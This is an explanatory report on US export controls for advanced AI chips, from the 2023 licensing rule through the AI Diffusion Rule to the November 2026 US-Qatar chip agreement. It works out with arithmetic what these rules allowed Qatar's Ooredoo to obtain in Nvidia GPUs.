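# US AI chip export controls, the AI Diffusion Rule and Ooredoo's access to GPUs in Qatar

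## Why did Nvidia chips bound for Qatar need a US licence?

The United States uses export controls to restrict who can receive the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), most of which come from the American company Nvidia. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China. A year later it added a licence requirement for much of the Middle East, including Qatar, because officials feared that Chinese companies would obtain or rent the chips there. The US has since changed the terms more than once, first in the short-lived AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 and most recently in a chip agreement with Qatar in November 2026.

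Ooredoo, a telecoms group based in Doha, is one of the companies these rules affect. The Qatari state owns a majority of it, but its shares also trade on the Qatar and Abu Dhabi stock exchanges. It serves customers in ten countries and had revenue of 23 billion riyals (about $6.3 billion) in 2023. In June 2024 it signed an agreement with Nvidia to put graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip most used to train and run AI models, into its data centres. Delivering the most powerful GPUs to Doha required a US licence.

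### Who applies, and for which chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. An export licence is its permission for a seller to ship a controlled item to a named buyer abroad. The seller, such as Nvidia or a manufacturer that builds Nvidia's GPUs into servers, applies for the licence. Ooredoo can supply details about its data centres and customers, but it does not file the application. In November 2023 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that US rules required licences for some exports to China and parts of the Middle East, and Fortune (2023) reported that the company was working with customers to secure permission. A signed contract therefore does not guarantee that a Qatari buyer will receive the chips. Outsiders can rarely follow an application because BIS does not normally publish individual licences.

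Whether a chip needs a licence depends first on how fast it is. BIS measures this by total processing performance (TPP), and the definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), a step that AI models repeat an enormous number of times. The chip industry counts this as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS usually equals the operations-per-second figure on the chip's datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Many chips process short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by the bit length puts the different speeds on a common scale. If a chip still has several possible TPP values,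 the highest one counts.

Take the H100, one of Nvidia's leading data centre GPUs in 2023. The Nvidia product page lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100 SXM, the fastest version. That number cannot go straight into the formula. It assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the arithmetic because many of the values are zero, and BIS counts only dense calculations, which do without the shortcut. A footnote in an Nvidia datasheet supplies the correction, which is to halve the figure:

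3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion operations per second

1,979 × 8 bits = a TPP of 15,832

The 16-bit speed leads to the same answer, because the chip performs half as many operations on numbers twice as long. The threshold for the strictest category of chip is 4,800, so the H100 exceeds it more than three times over. (Someone who forgot to halve the figure would still reach the right conclusion about the H100, but could easily misclassify a weaker chip.)

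A second test covers smaller chips. A data centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 falls in the strictest category if its performance density, meaning TPP divided by the area of the relevant silicon in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more. Without this test, a buyer could get round the limit by ordering more small chips. BIS also created a licence exception that let sellers export a band of weaker data centre chips, below the strictest category, without applying for a licence. Sellers using the exception had to notify BIS in advance for China but not for Qatar.

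### How Qatar came under the rules

Nvidia disclosed a licence requirement for the Middle East before BIS published one. In a filing dated 28 August 2023, which Arab News quoted in *US curbs AI chip exports from Nvidia to some Middle East countries*, the company said the US government had informed it of an additional requirement during the quarter that ended in July. The requirement applied to some H100s, and some of the older A100s, going to certain customers and regions, "including some countries in the Middle East". Nvidia did not name the countries, so the filing does not show whether Qatar was among them. The South China Morning Post noted in *Nvidia's AI chips hit with new curbs for export* that Nvidia also gave no reason for the requirement. Nvidia said the requirement did not affect a meaningful portion of its revenue, which is easy to believe because all the countries outside the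 United States, China and Taiwan together brought in 13.9 percent of its sales that quarter.

BIS published the rule in October 2023, and it took effect on 17 November. It extended the 2022 controls, which had applied to China and Macau, to countries in the existing groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile proliferation) and D:5 (US arms embargoes). It left out any country that also belonged to A:5 or A:6, two groups of closer partners. AI chips bound for Qatar came to need a licence because Qatar is in D:4, as are Kuwait, Oman, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

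The US used such a blunt list because of concerns about China. One was diversion, in which exported chips are illegally passed on to a buyer or country that isn't allowed to have them. The Bureau of Industry and Security pointed to credible reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. It wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries, particularly those with commercial and research ties to China in AI. The Bureau was also worried about remote access, in which people use chips in another country over the internet, usually by renting them. An engineer in Shenzhen could use a GPU in Doha this way without the chip leaving Qatar. The same reports described Chinese companies using controlled chips in data centres they operated outside China.

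The rule did much more about the first of these worries than the second. It required a licence for chips going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country, even if the data centre was outside those countries. But it did not prohibit a Qatari data centre from renting computing time to a Chinese customer. BIS wrote that it was still working out how to regulate such rentals, and it asked cloud companies to comment on possible requirements to check their customers' identities. In the meantime, its main way to control a data centre in the Gulf was the licence for the chips themselves, which it could refuse or grant with conditions.

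On paper, the licensing policy favoured sales to Qatar. For countries outside D:5, the group under US arms embargoes, BIS would review applications under a presumption of approval (Macau excepted), meaning it would grant a licence unless it had a specific reason to refuse. A presumption of denial applied to China and the other D:5 countries, and to buyers anywhere in the listed country groups whose parent company was based in a D:5 country. Ooredoo is headquartered in Qatar, which is outside D:5, so the presumption of approval applied to a seller seeking a licence to ship GPUs to it.

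### Delays in 2024

A presumption of approval does not set how long BIS takes to decide on an application. In May 2024, a Bloomberg story carried by the freight trade journal AJOT reported that US officials had slowed licensing for large shipments of AI chips to the Middle East while they reviewed the security implications of AI development in the region. Over several weeks, they had delayed or not answered applications, including some for sales to Qatar. It was unclear how long the review would last, and there was no firm definition of a "large" shipment.

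This is fairly thin evidence about Qatar. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, only one mentioned Qatari customers, and the story does not identify any buyer or give the number of applications. The evidence for delays in general is stronger, because the Commerce Department did not dispute them in the statement Bloomberg quoted, and described a thorough review involving several agencies. Thea Kendler, the department's official in charge of export administration, had visited Qatar and three of its neighbours for talks that month.

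Bloomberg's sources said officials wanted time to settle on a strategy for advanced chips overseas, including who would manage and secure the data centres. Licences were also a major part of the negotiations over Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. By then the licence seems to have become a bargaining tool, which the government could use for as long as it left an application open. This made the formal leniency of the 2023 rule less useful to a buyer in Doha.

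### What Ooredoo and Nvidia agreed in June 2024

Ooredoo and Nvidia signed their agreement on 19 June 2024 at an industry conference in Copenhagen. Ooredoo announced that it was becoming an Nvidia Cloud Partner and planned to install "thousands" of Nvidia Tensor Core GPUs in its data centres to serve governments, companies and startups in Qatar, Algeria, Tunisia, Oman, Kuwait and the Maldives. Customers would be able to rent the GPUs on demand or have the hardware on their own premises.

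In a Reuters report, *Nvidia to launch in Middle East amid U.S. curbs on AI exports*, Mills (2024) quoted Ooredoo's chief executive, Aziz Aluthman Fakhroo, as predicting that the company's business clients would have services their competitors would probably lack for another 18 to 24 months. Fakhroo did not explain how he reached that estimate, which is plausible only if the chips arrive promptly. Ooredoo and Nvidia did not disclose the deal's value. Ooredoo also declined to say which Nvidia technology it would install, because that would depend on availability and demand.

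It is impossible to tell how much of the plan needed a licence without knowing which type of chip it involved. "Tensor Core GPU" is Nvidia's name for a family of products that includes the H100. Thousands of H100s for Doha would certainly have needed licences, and might well have counted as a large shipment under the review then in progress. Weaker data centre chips could have gone there under the licence exception, without an application.

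The location mattered just as much, because the October 2023 rule covered only certain groups of countries. Of the six countries in the announcement, Qatar, Kuwait and Oman were in those groups, while Algeria, Tunisia and the Maldives were not. Under that rule, Nvidia could have shipped H100s to an Ooredoo data centre in Tunis without a licence if the shipment raised no other concern, such as a military user or a Chinese parent company. Sending those chips on to Doha would have required a licence, because the rule also covered re-exports, but the rule would not have stopped a customer in Doha from renting the chips while they stayed in Tunis. So Ooredoo could, in principle, have begun in North Africa and served Qatar from there, although that would have fitted poorly with its promise of a local cloud for each country.

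Electricity was not an obvious obstacle. Ooredoo had 40 megawatts of data centre capacity, according to Mills, and was spending $1 billion to add another 20 to 25. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 5,000 of them would need up to 3.5 megawatts, plus power for the servers and cooling. Even with a generous allowance for those, "thousands" of GPUs would have fitted into the planned expansion.

In June 2024 the companies announced a partnership and a plan, but no US licence, number of GPUs for each country or delivery date. Nvidia itself grants the status of Nvidia Cloud Partner, which carries no US government approval. BIS publishes little, so someone may already have obtained a licence without announcing it. The deal is good evidence of what Ooredoo wanted but no evidence of what it received.

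### Approval in advance for data centres

At the end of September 2024, BIS extended its validated end user programme to data centres in countries where advanced chips needed a licence, except those in D:5. The programme had until then served buyers in China and India. Under it, the US government approves an operator in advance, and sellers can then ship to that operator without a licence for each delivery. Qatar was eligible, so data centre operators such as Ooredoo could apply for themselves instead of waiting for a seller to do it.

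Under the rule in the Federal Register (2024), an applicant must submit a list of its current and potential customers, its dealings with organisations on US sanctions and military lists, its physical and cyber security plans, and an account of how much computing power each use requires. A committee from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments reviews the request. It also considers whether the host country's government has given Washington assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology, so an operator cannot complete the process alone. If the committee agrees, BIS issues a letter listing the permitted items and the conditions, which can include inspections by US officials and a ban on providing computing power above set limits to countries of concern. The operator must also report to BIS twice a year.

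BIS could use the programme to deal with remote access, which the 2023 rule had left largely open, by making control over tenants a condition of getting the chips. The programme suited GPUs that Ooredoo kept in its own data centres for customers to rent, but not its plan to place hardware on customers' premises, because a validated operator could move chips within a country only between its own approved sites. An authorisation covering Doha, Muscat and Kuwait City would presumably have needed assurances from three governments.

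No Qatari operator is known to have used the programme. BIS lists approved operators in a supplement to its regulations, so an approval would be public, but a request that was not approved might not be. Operators also had little time to use the programme before the AI Diffusion Rule overhauled it in January 2025, little more than three months after it opened to data centres.

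## What would the AI Diffusion Rule have allowed Qatar and Ooredoo to buy?

The AI Diffusion Rule would have let sellers ship about 50,000 H100s to Qatar under ordinary licences by the end of 2027, and more by other routes. Ooredoo's plan for "thousands" of GPUs would have fitted easily within that number. BIS issued the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, and gave sellers until 15 May to comply with most of it. In May, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule, so the deadline never took effect, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

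### Three groups of countries

The AI Diffusion Rule, officially the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to any country. It divided countries into three groups, which commentators call tiers, and set stricter terms for some than for others.

The top tier contained the United States and 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies from these countries could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The bottom tier contained Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, and the presumption of denial still applied to them. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, listed the members of both groups and defined the middle tier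 as every other country. That included Qatar and the five other countries in Ooredoo's June 2024 plan. (Ooredoo also has a mobile operator in Iraq, which was in the bottom tier, but the plan did not mention Iraq.)

BIS limited the top tier to countries whose governments had taken steps to prevent diversion and whose local companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served interests shared with the United States. The rule does not explain how BIS judged Qatar against these criteria.

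Earlier US controls had treated even small numbers of advanced chips as dangerous in certain countries, while the new rule mainly restricted large numbers of chips everywhere else. Training the most advanced models takes huge clusters of chips, and BIS wanted companies to build those clusters where the risk of diversion or misuse was low. It intended the middle tier to have enough computing power to develop "any AI models short of the frontier". The rule also controlled model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but only for unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

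### Small orders without a licence

The simplest route was a new licence exception called Low Processing Performance. It let each recipient import chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million per calendar year. For H100s, that comes to:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 1,700 chips

These chips did not count against any country's cap, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New U.S. AI Diffusion Policy*. The recipient had to certify that it was still within its yearly limit, and the exporter had to send BIS the certificate within 30 days of shipping. For a shipment of more than about 200 H100s, the exporter also had to notify BIS beforehand.

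This system relied heavily on buyers telling the truth. A buyer that had used up its allowance could get another company to order chips on its behalf, and the exporter would usually have no way of knowing. Fang-Wei Lin and Barath Harithas raised this problem in *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

The exception also excluded sales through distributors. Ooredoo could have used it to buy GPUs and rent them out, but not to resell them to Qatari companies. Those companies would have had to buy directly from an exporter, using their own allowances.

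Sellers might not have been able to use the Low Processing Performance exception for Qatar. A separate section of the export regulations lists the only exceptions allowed for advanced chips going to several country groups, including D:4, which contains Qatar. BIS revised that list in the same rule and left this exception off, which, read literally, would rule out using it for Qatar. But the section that creates the exception excludes only Macau, the arms-embargoed countries and companies based in them, and BIS's explanation is consistent with that. The omission looks like a drafting mistake, although a careful seller would have checked with BIS before shipping.

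### Licences and the country cap

For larger orders, the seller would still have applied for a licence. The presumption of approval for Qatar remained, but only until the chips licensed for the country reached 790 million TPP:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 49,900 H100s

After that, BIS would refuse applications as a matter of policy. The cap was a single allowance for all three years from 2025 to 2027. Chips exported before 2025 did not count towards it, and other chips stopped counting if they failed or left the country.

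The 49,900 H100s allowed under the cap would draw about 35 megawatts at full power, not counting the rest of the servers or cooling. That is close to the 40 megawatts of all Ooredoo's data centres in 2024. The cap was generous compared with what Ooredoo was running, but it would have seriously constrained a country that wanted to host some of the world's largest AI data centres.

Ooredoo would have had to share the cap with every other buyer in Qatar without advance approval. BIS planned to publish how much of each country's cap had been used, but Lin and Harithas pointed out that a company still couldn't be sure any room would remain when it completed a purchase. They expected companies to apply early to hold a place. They also asked how BIS would choose between applications that together exceeded the remaining cap, which the rule did not explain. One very large Qatari order could have left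 too little room for a modest one from Ooredoo.

BIS tried to discourage speculative applications. Sellers had to include a purchase order or an equivalent contract, although it could be conditional on getting the licence. A licence would generally last one year instead of the usual four.

Qatar's government could have raised the country's cap by making an agreement with Washington. In *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House offered to double the cap, to about 100,000 advanced GPUs, for governments that aligned their export controls, clean energy and technology security efforts with those of the United States. The rule allowed an increase of "up to 100%", so BIS could have granted less. No country had qualified when BIS published the rule.

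### Approval in advance

A few months after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) launched its validated end user programme for data centres, the rule also split it into national and universal versions. BIS confirmed in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that chips sent to either kind of validated end user would not count against the country cap.

Ooredoo could have applied to be a national validated end user. Each approved company had its own limit in each country, which rose every quarter from 633 million TPP in early 2025 (about 40,000 H100s) to 1.58 billion by the end of that year (about 100,000) and finally 5.06 billion in 2027 (about 320,000). By then, one approved company could have installed more than six times as much computing power in Qatar as all the buyers without approval combined. BIS set these limits to keep each company about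 a year behind the cluster size needed for the most advanced models.

Ooredoo could not have become a national validated end user on its own. The security guidelines in the regulatory text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), made a company eligible for this status only if its government had an arrangement with the United States. Under another passage, Washington "may" seek assurances from that government first, so BIS might have had some flexibility.

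The guidelines also set detailed conditions for the data centres:

- Compliance with security controls at the level of FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services, with a certificate from an outside assessor every year.
- No windows in the core server areas, and either a guard patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.
- Vetting of anyone with unescorted access to the data centre, including checks for past work for the Chinese government or military.

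An applicant also had to show it could verify that its chips had stayed in the approved country. One method BIS suggested was measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers.

A condition on suppliers might have been harder for Ooredoo to meet. Validated end users had to end their dependence on equipment on the US Federal Communications Commission's list of security risks, which includes products from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Many telecoms operators outside the United States use such equipment in their mobile networks. The rule is unclear about whether an operator would have had to remove it from its mobile network or only keep it out of its data centres.

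Universal status was for companies whose ultimate parent was in a top-tier country, which ruled out Ooredoo. An American company such as Microsoft could have used it to build data centres in Qatar and elsewhere under one authorisation. It would have had to keep at least half its AI computing power in the United States and at least 75 percent in the top tier as a whole, with no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the top tier.

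The number of chips allowed under the 7 percent limit depended on the company's size. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide could have put 7,000 in Qatar, while one with a million could have put 70,000 there, well above the country's ordinary cap. But a company could have placed only 25 percent of its computing power in the middle tier as a whole. Three countries at the full 7 percent would have left 4 percent for all the others, so Qatar would have been competing for a share with neighbours such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

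Ooredoo might still have earned money from this route by providing a building, electricity and physical security for an American company's GPUs. It could not have operated the GPUs, because any operator other than the owner also needed universal status.

### An example: 5,000 H100s for Qatar

Suppose, purely as an assumption, that Ooredoo wanted 5,000 H100s for its Qatari data centres in one calendar year. The order would have had a total TPP of:

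5,000 × 15,832 = 79,160,000

An order of 5,000 chips would have been almost three times the yearly limit of the low-volume exception. A licence would have been the obvious choice, and the order would have used 10 percent of Qatar's cap, or 5 percent if the cap were doubled. Ooredoo could also have imported 1,700 chips under the exception and licensed the other 3,300, which would have reduced its share of the cap to 6.6 percent. The exception's limit reset each January, so a buyer willing to spread the order over three years could have covered all of it with the exception.

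National validated status would have allowed far more than the 5,000 chips ordered, but it also required security work and an agreement between governments, which make it an unlikely choice for an order that size. It would have made more sense if Ooredoo expected to grow much larger. Under the universal route, an American company would have needed at least 71,429 H100-equivalents worldwide before it could place 5,000 in Qatar.

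Because the rule set its limits in TPP, buyers could get fewer chips if they chose newer ones. Nvidia's B200 is a Blackwell chip, one generation newer than the H100. In Nvidia's standard eight-GPU servers, each B200 performs about 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying 4,500 by eight bits gives a TPP of about 36,000, or 2.3 times that of an H100.

| Route | Limit in H100s | Limit in B200s |
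|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception, per recipient per year | 1,700 | 750 |
| Licences for all of Qatar, 2025 to 2027 | 49,900 | 21,900 |
| The same, with the cap doubled | 99,800 | 43,900 |
| National validated end user in Qatar, end of 2025 | 100,000 | 44,000 |
| National validated end user in Qatar, 2027 | 319,900 | 140,700 |

An order of 5,000 B200s would have used 23 percent of Qatar's cap, compared with 10 percent for 5,000 H100s. If Ooredoo only wanted the computing power of 5,000 H100s, it could have bought about 2,200 B200s and used the same 10 percent.

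In a middle-tier country, validated end users would have needed permission from BIS to train a model covered by the weight controls. This would hardly have affected a cluster this small. At 16-bit precision, 5,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed (another assumption) would need about 19 months to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. Customers could still have run existing models on the GPUs or trained smaller ones.

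### Would Ooredoo's subsidiaries have counted separately?

Under the AI Diffusion Rule's low-volume exception, Ooredoo and its subsidiaries would probably have shared one allowance of 1,700 H100s a year. The regulatory text, which has legal force, defines the recipient as "the ultimate parent entity that has ultimate ownership" of the chips. BIS's introduction to the rule instead describes the recipient as the entity that owns the chips. On that reading, Ooredoo's subsidiaries in Tunisia and Oman could each have imported 1,700 H100s a year.

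The definition could have been even less favourable to Ooredoo, because the Qatari state owns most of the company. If BIS had treated the state as the ultimate parent, Ooredoo might have had to share its 1,700 chips with other state-controlled companies. The text does not address government shareholders, so Ooredoo would have needed an answer from BIS.

The other limits applied to each country separately. A licence for an Ooredoo data centre in Tunis would have counted against Tunisia's cap, not Qatar's. As a national validated end user, Ooredoo would have needed a separate authorisation for each country and received a separate limit in each. Operating in six countries would therefore have given it access to six country caps, even if it had only one low-volume allowance.

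### What changed for Ooredoo's markets

Sellers already needed licences for Qatar, Kuwait and Oman under the earlier controls, so the main new restriction for these countries was the cap. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) describes the earlier controls as a "simple line drawn around China and a small handful of countries", which understates how far they reached into the Gulf. The new rule was more lenient for small buyers, assuming the low-volume exception applied to these countries.

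The change would have been greater for Algeria, Tunisia and the Maldives, which would have come under country-based controls for the first time, with the same cap as Qatar. Ooredoo could still have served Doha from Tunis, but the cap would have limited the number of GPUs it could use there.

The new rule did little about the delays Gulf buyers had faced in 2024. It set a 30-day target for decisions on universal validated end users, but none for national validated end users or ordinary licences.

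BIS brought the new exceptions and authorisations into effect in January so that companies could use them before 15 May 2025. Until then, sellers could also keep following the old rules. A government notice to exporters, *New BIS License Type C75*, announced a code for declaring shipments under the low-volume exception, so the exception was working in practice, although the code doesn't show that anyone used it for Qatar. Shipments already on their way to port on 15 May would have had until 16 June to arrive.

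## What happened to Qatar's chip access and Ooredoo's plans after May 2025?

After May 2025, sellers still needed a US licence to ship Nvidia's best chips to Qatar, but they no longer faced a cap on the country's total. In November 2026, the US government agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar and set none aside for Ooredoo. By then, Ooredoo had opened an AI cloud in Qatar and committed $800 million to another in Indonesia.

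### The slow end of the AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was rescinding the rule. In its press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS complained that the rule would have burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. BIS also promised a regulation to formalize the rescission and, later, a replacement rule.

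In May 2025, the Commerce Department issued two versions of a press release on rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. Commerce "announced" a rescission in the web version but "initiated" one in the PDF. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out the difference in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). A press release can't repeal a regulation, and Commerce told GAO that it had only started the process and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations until the process was complete. In May 2026, GAO concluded that the order not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress.

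BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda had described the planned rule as rescinding parts of the AI Diffusion Rule and adding a "more streamlined framework".

The US government discussed turning its deals with Gulf states into a general system. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, orders of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 GPUs would have received a quick review. A single operator planning 200,000 or more in one country would have had to invest in American AI infrastructure, and its government would have had to give Washington security assurances. Commerce confirmed that it was discussing how to formalise the Gulf approach but denied that it was bringing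 back the AI Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous".

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule took effect at once, although BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change it. The changes BIS announced do not include the investment requirement or the scale based on order size. The new rule replaces the AI Diffusion Rule without setting up another worldwide system of tiers and caps.

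### Qatar still needed licences

The legal confusion made little difference to a large order for Doha, which needed a licence under both the AI Diffusion Rule and the October 2023 requirement that applied if sellers disregarded that rule, as BIS was doing. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis advised clients in *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* that the older rules continued to apply, including the presumption of approval for countries such as Qatar. The November 2026 rule then restored the older requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 (which includes Qatar) and D:5, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

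It was less clear whether small orders needed a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule's low-volume exception stayed in the regulations until November 2026, but BIS was acting as though the whole rule were no longer in force. Morrison Foerster noted that it was unclear which parts remained valid, so a careful seller would have applied for a licence.

In guidance issued in May 2025, BIS also warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break US export rules, because it presumed that Huawei had developed or produced them in violation of those rules. Ooredoo therefore could not treat Huawei as a safe second supplier if Washington delayed Nvidia's chips. Other guidance covered cloud companies that trained models for Chinese customers. According to Kirkland & Ellis, a chip seller might need a licence if it knew that such a model was for military intelligence or weapons of mass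 destruction.

The November 2026 rule goes much further on remote access. A seller now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre, wherever it is, if the seller knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau, China or another arms-embargoed country. For H100s, that works out at:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 760 chips

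BIS will decide these applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on a social network, are exempt. A data centre that was already above the threshold has 90 days from 19 November to obtain the licence it needs to continue.

Ooredoo would have to watch this threshold if it rented GPUs to Chinese companies. BIS counts "linked data centers", which are networked sites that share resources and balance workloads as a single system, together. Dividing a Chinese customer's work among Doha, Muscat and Tunis therefore might not keep Ooredoo below 12 million TPP.

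### The agreement of November 2026

The Trump administration negotiated with individual governments instead of setting one cap for every middle-tier country. In 2025 it authorised Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to buy up to 35,000 chips each, according to *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026), a Dow Jones report carried by Morningstar. Sellers could already apply for licences to export GPUs to the Gulf, so the report's description of major exports as previously "prohibited" is too strong. The terms for the Emirates included investing a dollar in American AI infrastructure for each dollar they spent on their own, Tom's Hardware reported.

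Qatar signed its own deal with the United States on 23 November 2026, four days after the new rule took effect. According to The Peninsula's *Qatar, US sign agreement and MOU to expand cooperation in AI* (2026), the two governments signed the deal and a memorandum of understanding in Washington alongside their annual strategic dialogue, and the package also covered critical minerals and rare earths. The terms are in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI in general.

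Commerce agreed to authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028:

- Up to 100,000 for Qai, Qatar's national AI company.
- Up to 200,000 for data centres in Qatar that US companies operate.

The department put the value at tens of billions of dollars. It described the security requirements as rigorous and said they covered physical access, remote access and checks on customers' identities. BIS will monitor compliance. The announcement gives no further detail, so it is hard to judge how demanding these conditions are. It also doesn't specify which chips count as "advanced". It mentions no matching investment like the Emirati one, but it does refer to an economic partnership from May 2025 that includes Qatari investment in the United States.

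The new total is bigger than the AI Diffusion Rule's cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, but how much bigger depends on the chip. The table below multiplies the new chip counts by about 15,800 TPP for an H100 or 36,000 for a B200.

| Allocation | If all are H100s | If all are B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Qai, 100,000 chips | 1.58 billion TPP (2.0 times the old cap) | 3.6 billion TPP (4.6 times) |
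| US operators, 200,000 chips | 3.17 billion TPP (4.0 times) | 7.2 billion TPP (9.1 times) |
| Total, 300,000 chips | 4.75 billion TPP (6.0 times) | 10.8 billion TPP (13.7 times) |

The bottom row exaggerates the change, because the old cap did not cover American companies with universal validated status. Qai's 100,000 chips are the fairer comparison. If BIS had doubled Qatar's cap, the new limit would have been 1.58 billion TPP, almost exactly what Qai would get if it bought only H100s. A Qatari company that qualified as a national validated end user could have had up to 140,700 B200s by 2027, compared with 100,000 chips for Qai through 2028.

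The new agreement looks more generous to American operators. Under the old 7 percent limit, one company, or several combined, would have needed the equivalent of nearly 2.9 million H100s worldwide to put 200,000 in Qatar.

The new agreement also covers a shorter period, about 25 months instead of three years. More importantly, it limits the number of chips, whereas the old cap limited their computing power. Qai can buy up to 100,000 chips of whatever generation the licences allow, and by 2028 it will probably want something faster than a B200. The table may therefore understate how much computing power Qatar ends up with. It may also overstate it, because Qatar may not buy all 100,000 chips.

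### What Ooredoo has in Qatar

Ooredoo got some Nvidia chips into Qatar before the agreement. In July 2025, 13 months after signing with Nvidia, it launched an AI cloud in the country that runs on Hopper GPUs, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100.

Neither the number of GPUs nor the US authorisation for shipping them appears to be public. If they are H100s or the similar H200s, the obvious explanation is that a seller obtained an ordinary licence. The seller may instead have used the low-volume exception, because BIS made it available in January 2025 and the chips could have left the United States before May. The launch shows that US controls did not completely block Ooredoo's access to GPUs, but not whether the company received the "thousands" it had planned for its region or only a few dozen.

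Ooredoo's data centre business has also grown. Ooredoo separated its data centres into a company called Mena Digital Hub, which became Syntys in March 2025 after an investment from Iron Mountain, an American data centre company. Ooredoo's chief executive, Aziz Aluthman Fakhroo, said that Syntys had started with 16 megawatts and had since doubled that, with another 4.5 megawatts on order (Hancock, 2026, *Qatar's Ooredoo, Nvidia, and Nokia unveil multi-billion-dollar AI compute platform*). Syntys aims to have more than 120 megawatts in the Middle East by 2030, a target Fakhroo expected to exceed comfortably.

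These figures are hard to reconcile with the 40 megawatts that Reuters attributed to Ooredoo in 2024. Perhaps Syntys did not take over every site, or the two numbers measure different things. About 32 megawatts would be plenty for a few thousand GPUs but far too little for Qai's full allocation, because 100,000 H100s would draw 70 megawatts at full power, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling.

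### Ways for Ooredoo to get more

Commerce did not name Ooredoo when it announced the agreement, and the two allocations add up to the full 300,000. It is unclear whether 300,000 is a ceiling for the whole country or only a promise to two groups of buyers. If it is a promise, Nvidia can still apply for a separate licence to supply Ooredoo, as it could before. The published terms don't rule this out, and an order of 5,000 chips would be small compared with the numbers Washington has just accepted. But Ooredoo would have no agreed quota to cite if an application stalled, as some did in 2024.

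Syntys could also provide space and electricity for an American company's GPUs. MEEZA, a rival Qatari data centre operator, has a similar deal, worth 444 million riyals (about $122 million), to supply 3.6 megawatts for global cloud and AI workloads, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Qatar's cloud and AI capacity grows with QAR 444mn MEEZA deal*. But the agreement refers to data centres "operated by U.S. companies", and it is unclear who counts as the operator if an American cloud company runs the servers while Syntys runs the building. Iron Mountain's investment probably doesn't settle this, since an American investor is not the same as an American operator.

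Ooredoo already works with American cloud companies. It signed an agreement with Oracle in February 2026, and Oracle would presumably qualify for the larger allocation if it ran its own GPUs in Qatar. Qualification would be much more doubtful if Ooredoo ran them on Oracle's behalf. Ooredoo's renewed deal with Google is less relevant because it provides AI services but no GPUs to rent out. Ooredoo will use Google's Gemini Enterprise software to automate work in its own Qatari business, according to Telecompaper's *Ooredoo Qatar renews Google Cloud partnership*.

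Or Ooredoo could work with Qai. The Qatari state owns Qai and most of Ooredoo, so it has an interest in making the allocation useful to both. Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026) reported on 4 October that Qai had chosen MEEZA for at least one GPU deployment. This was seven weeks before the US agreement, so Qai either had access to chips some other way or was preparing for chips it expected to receive.

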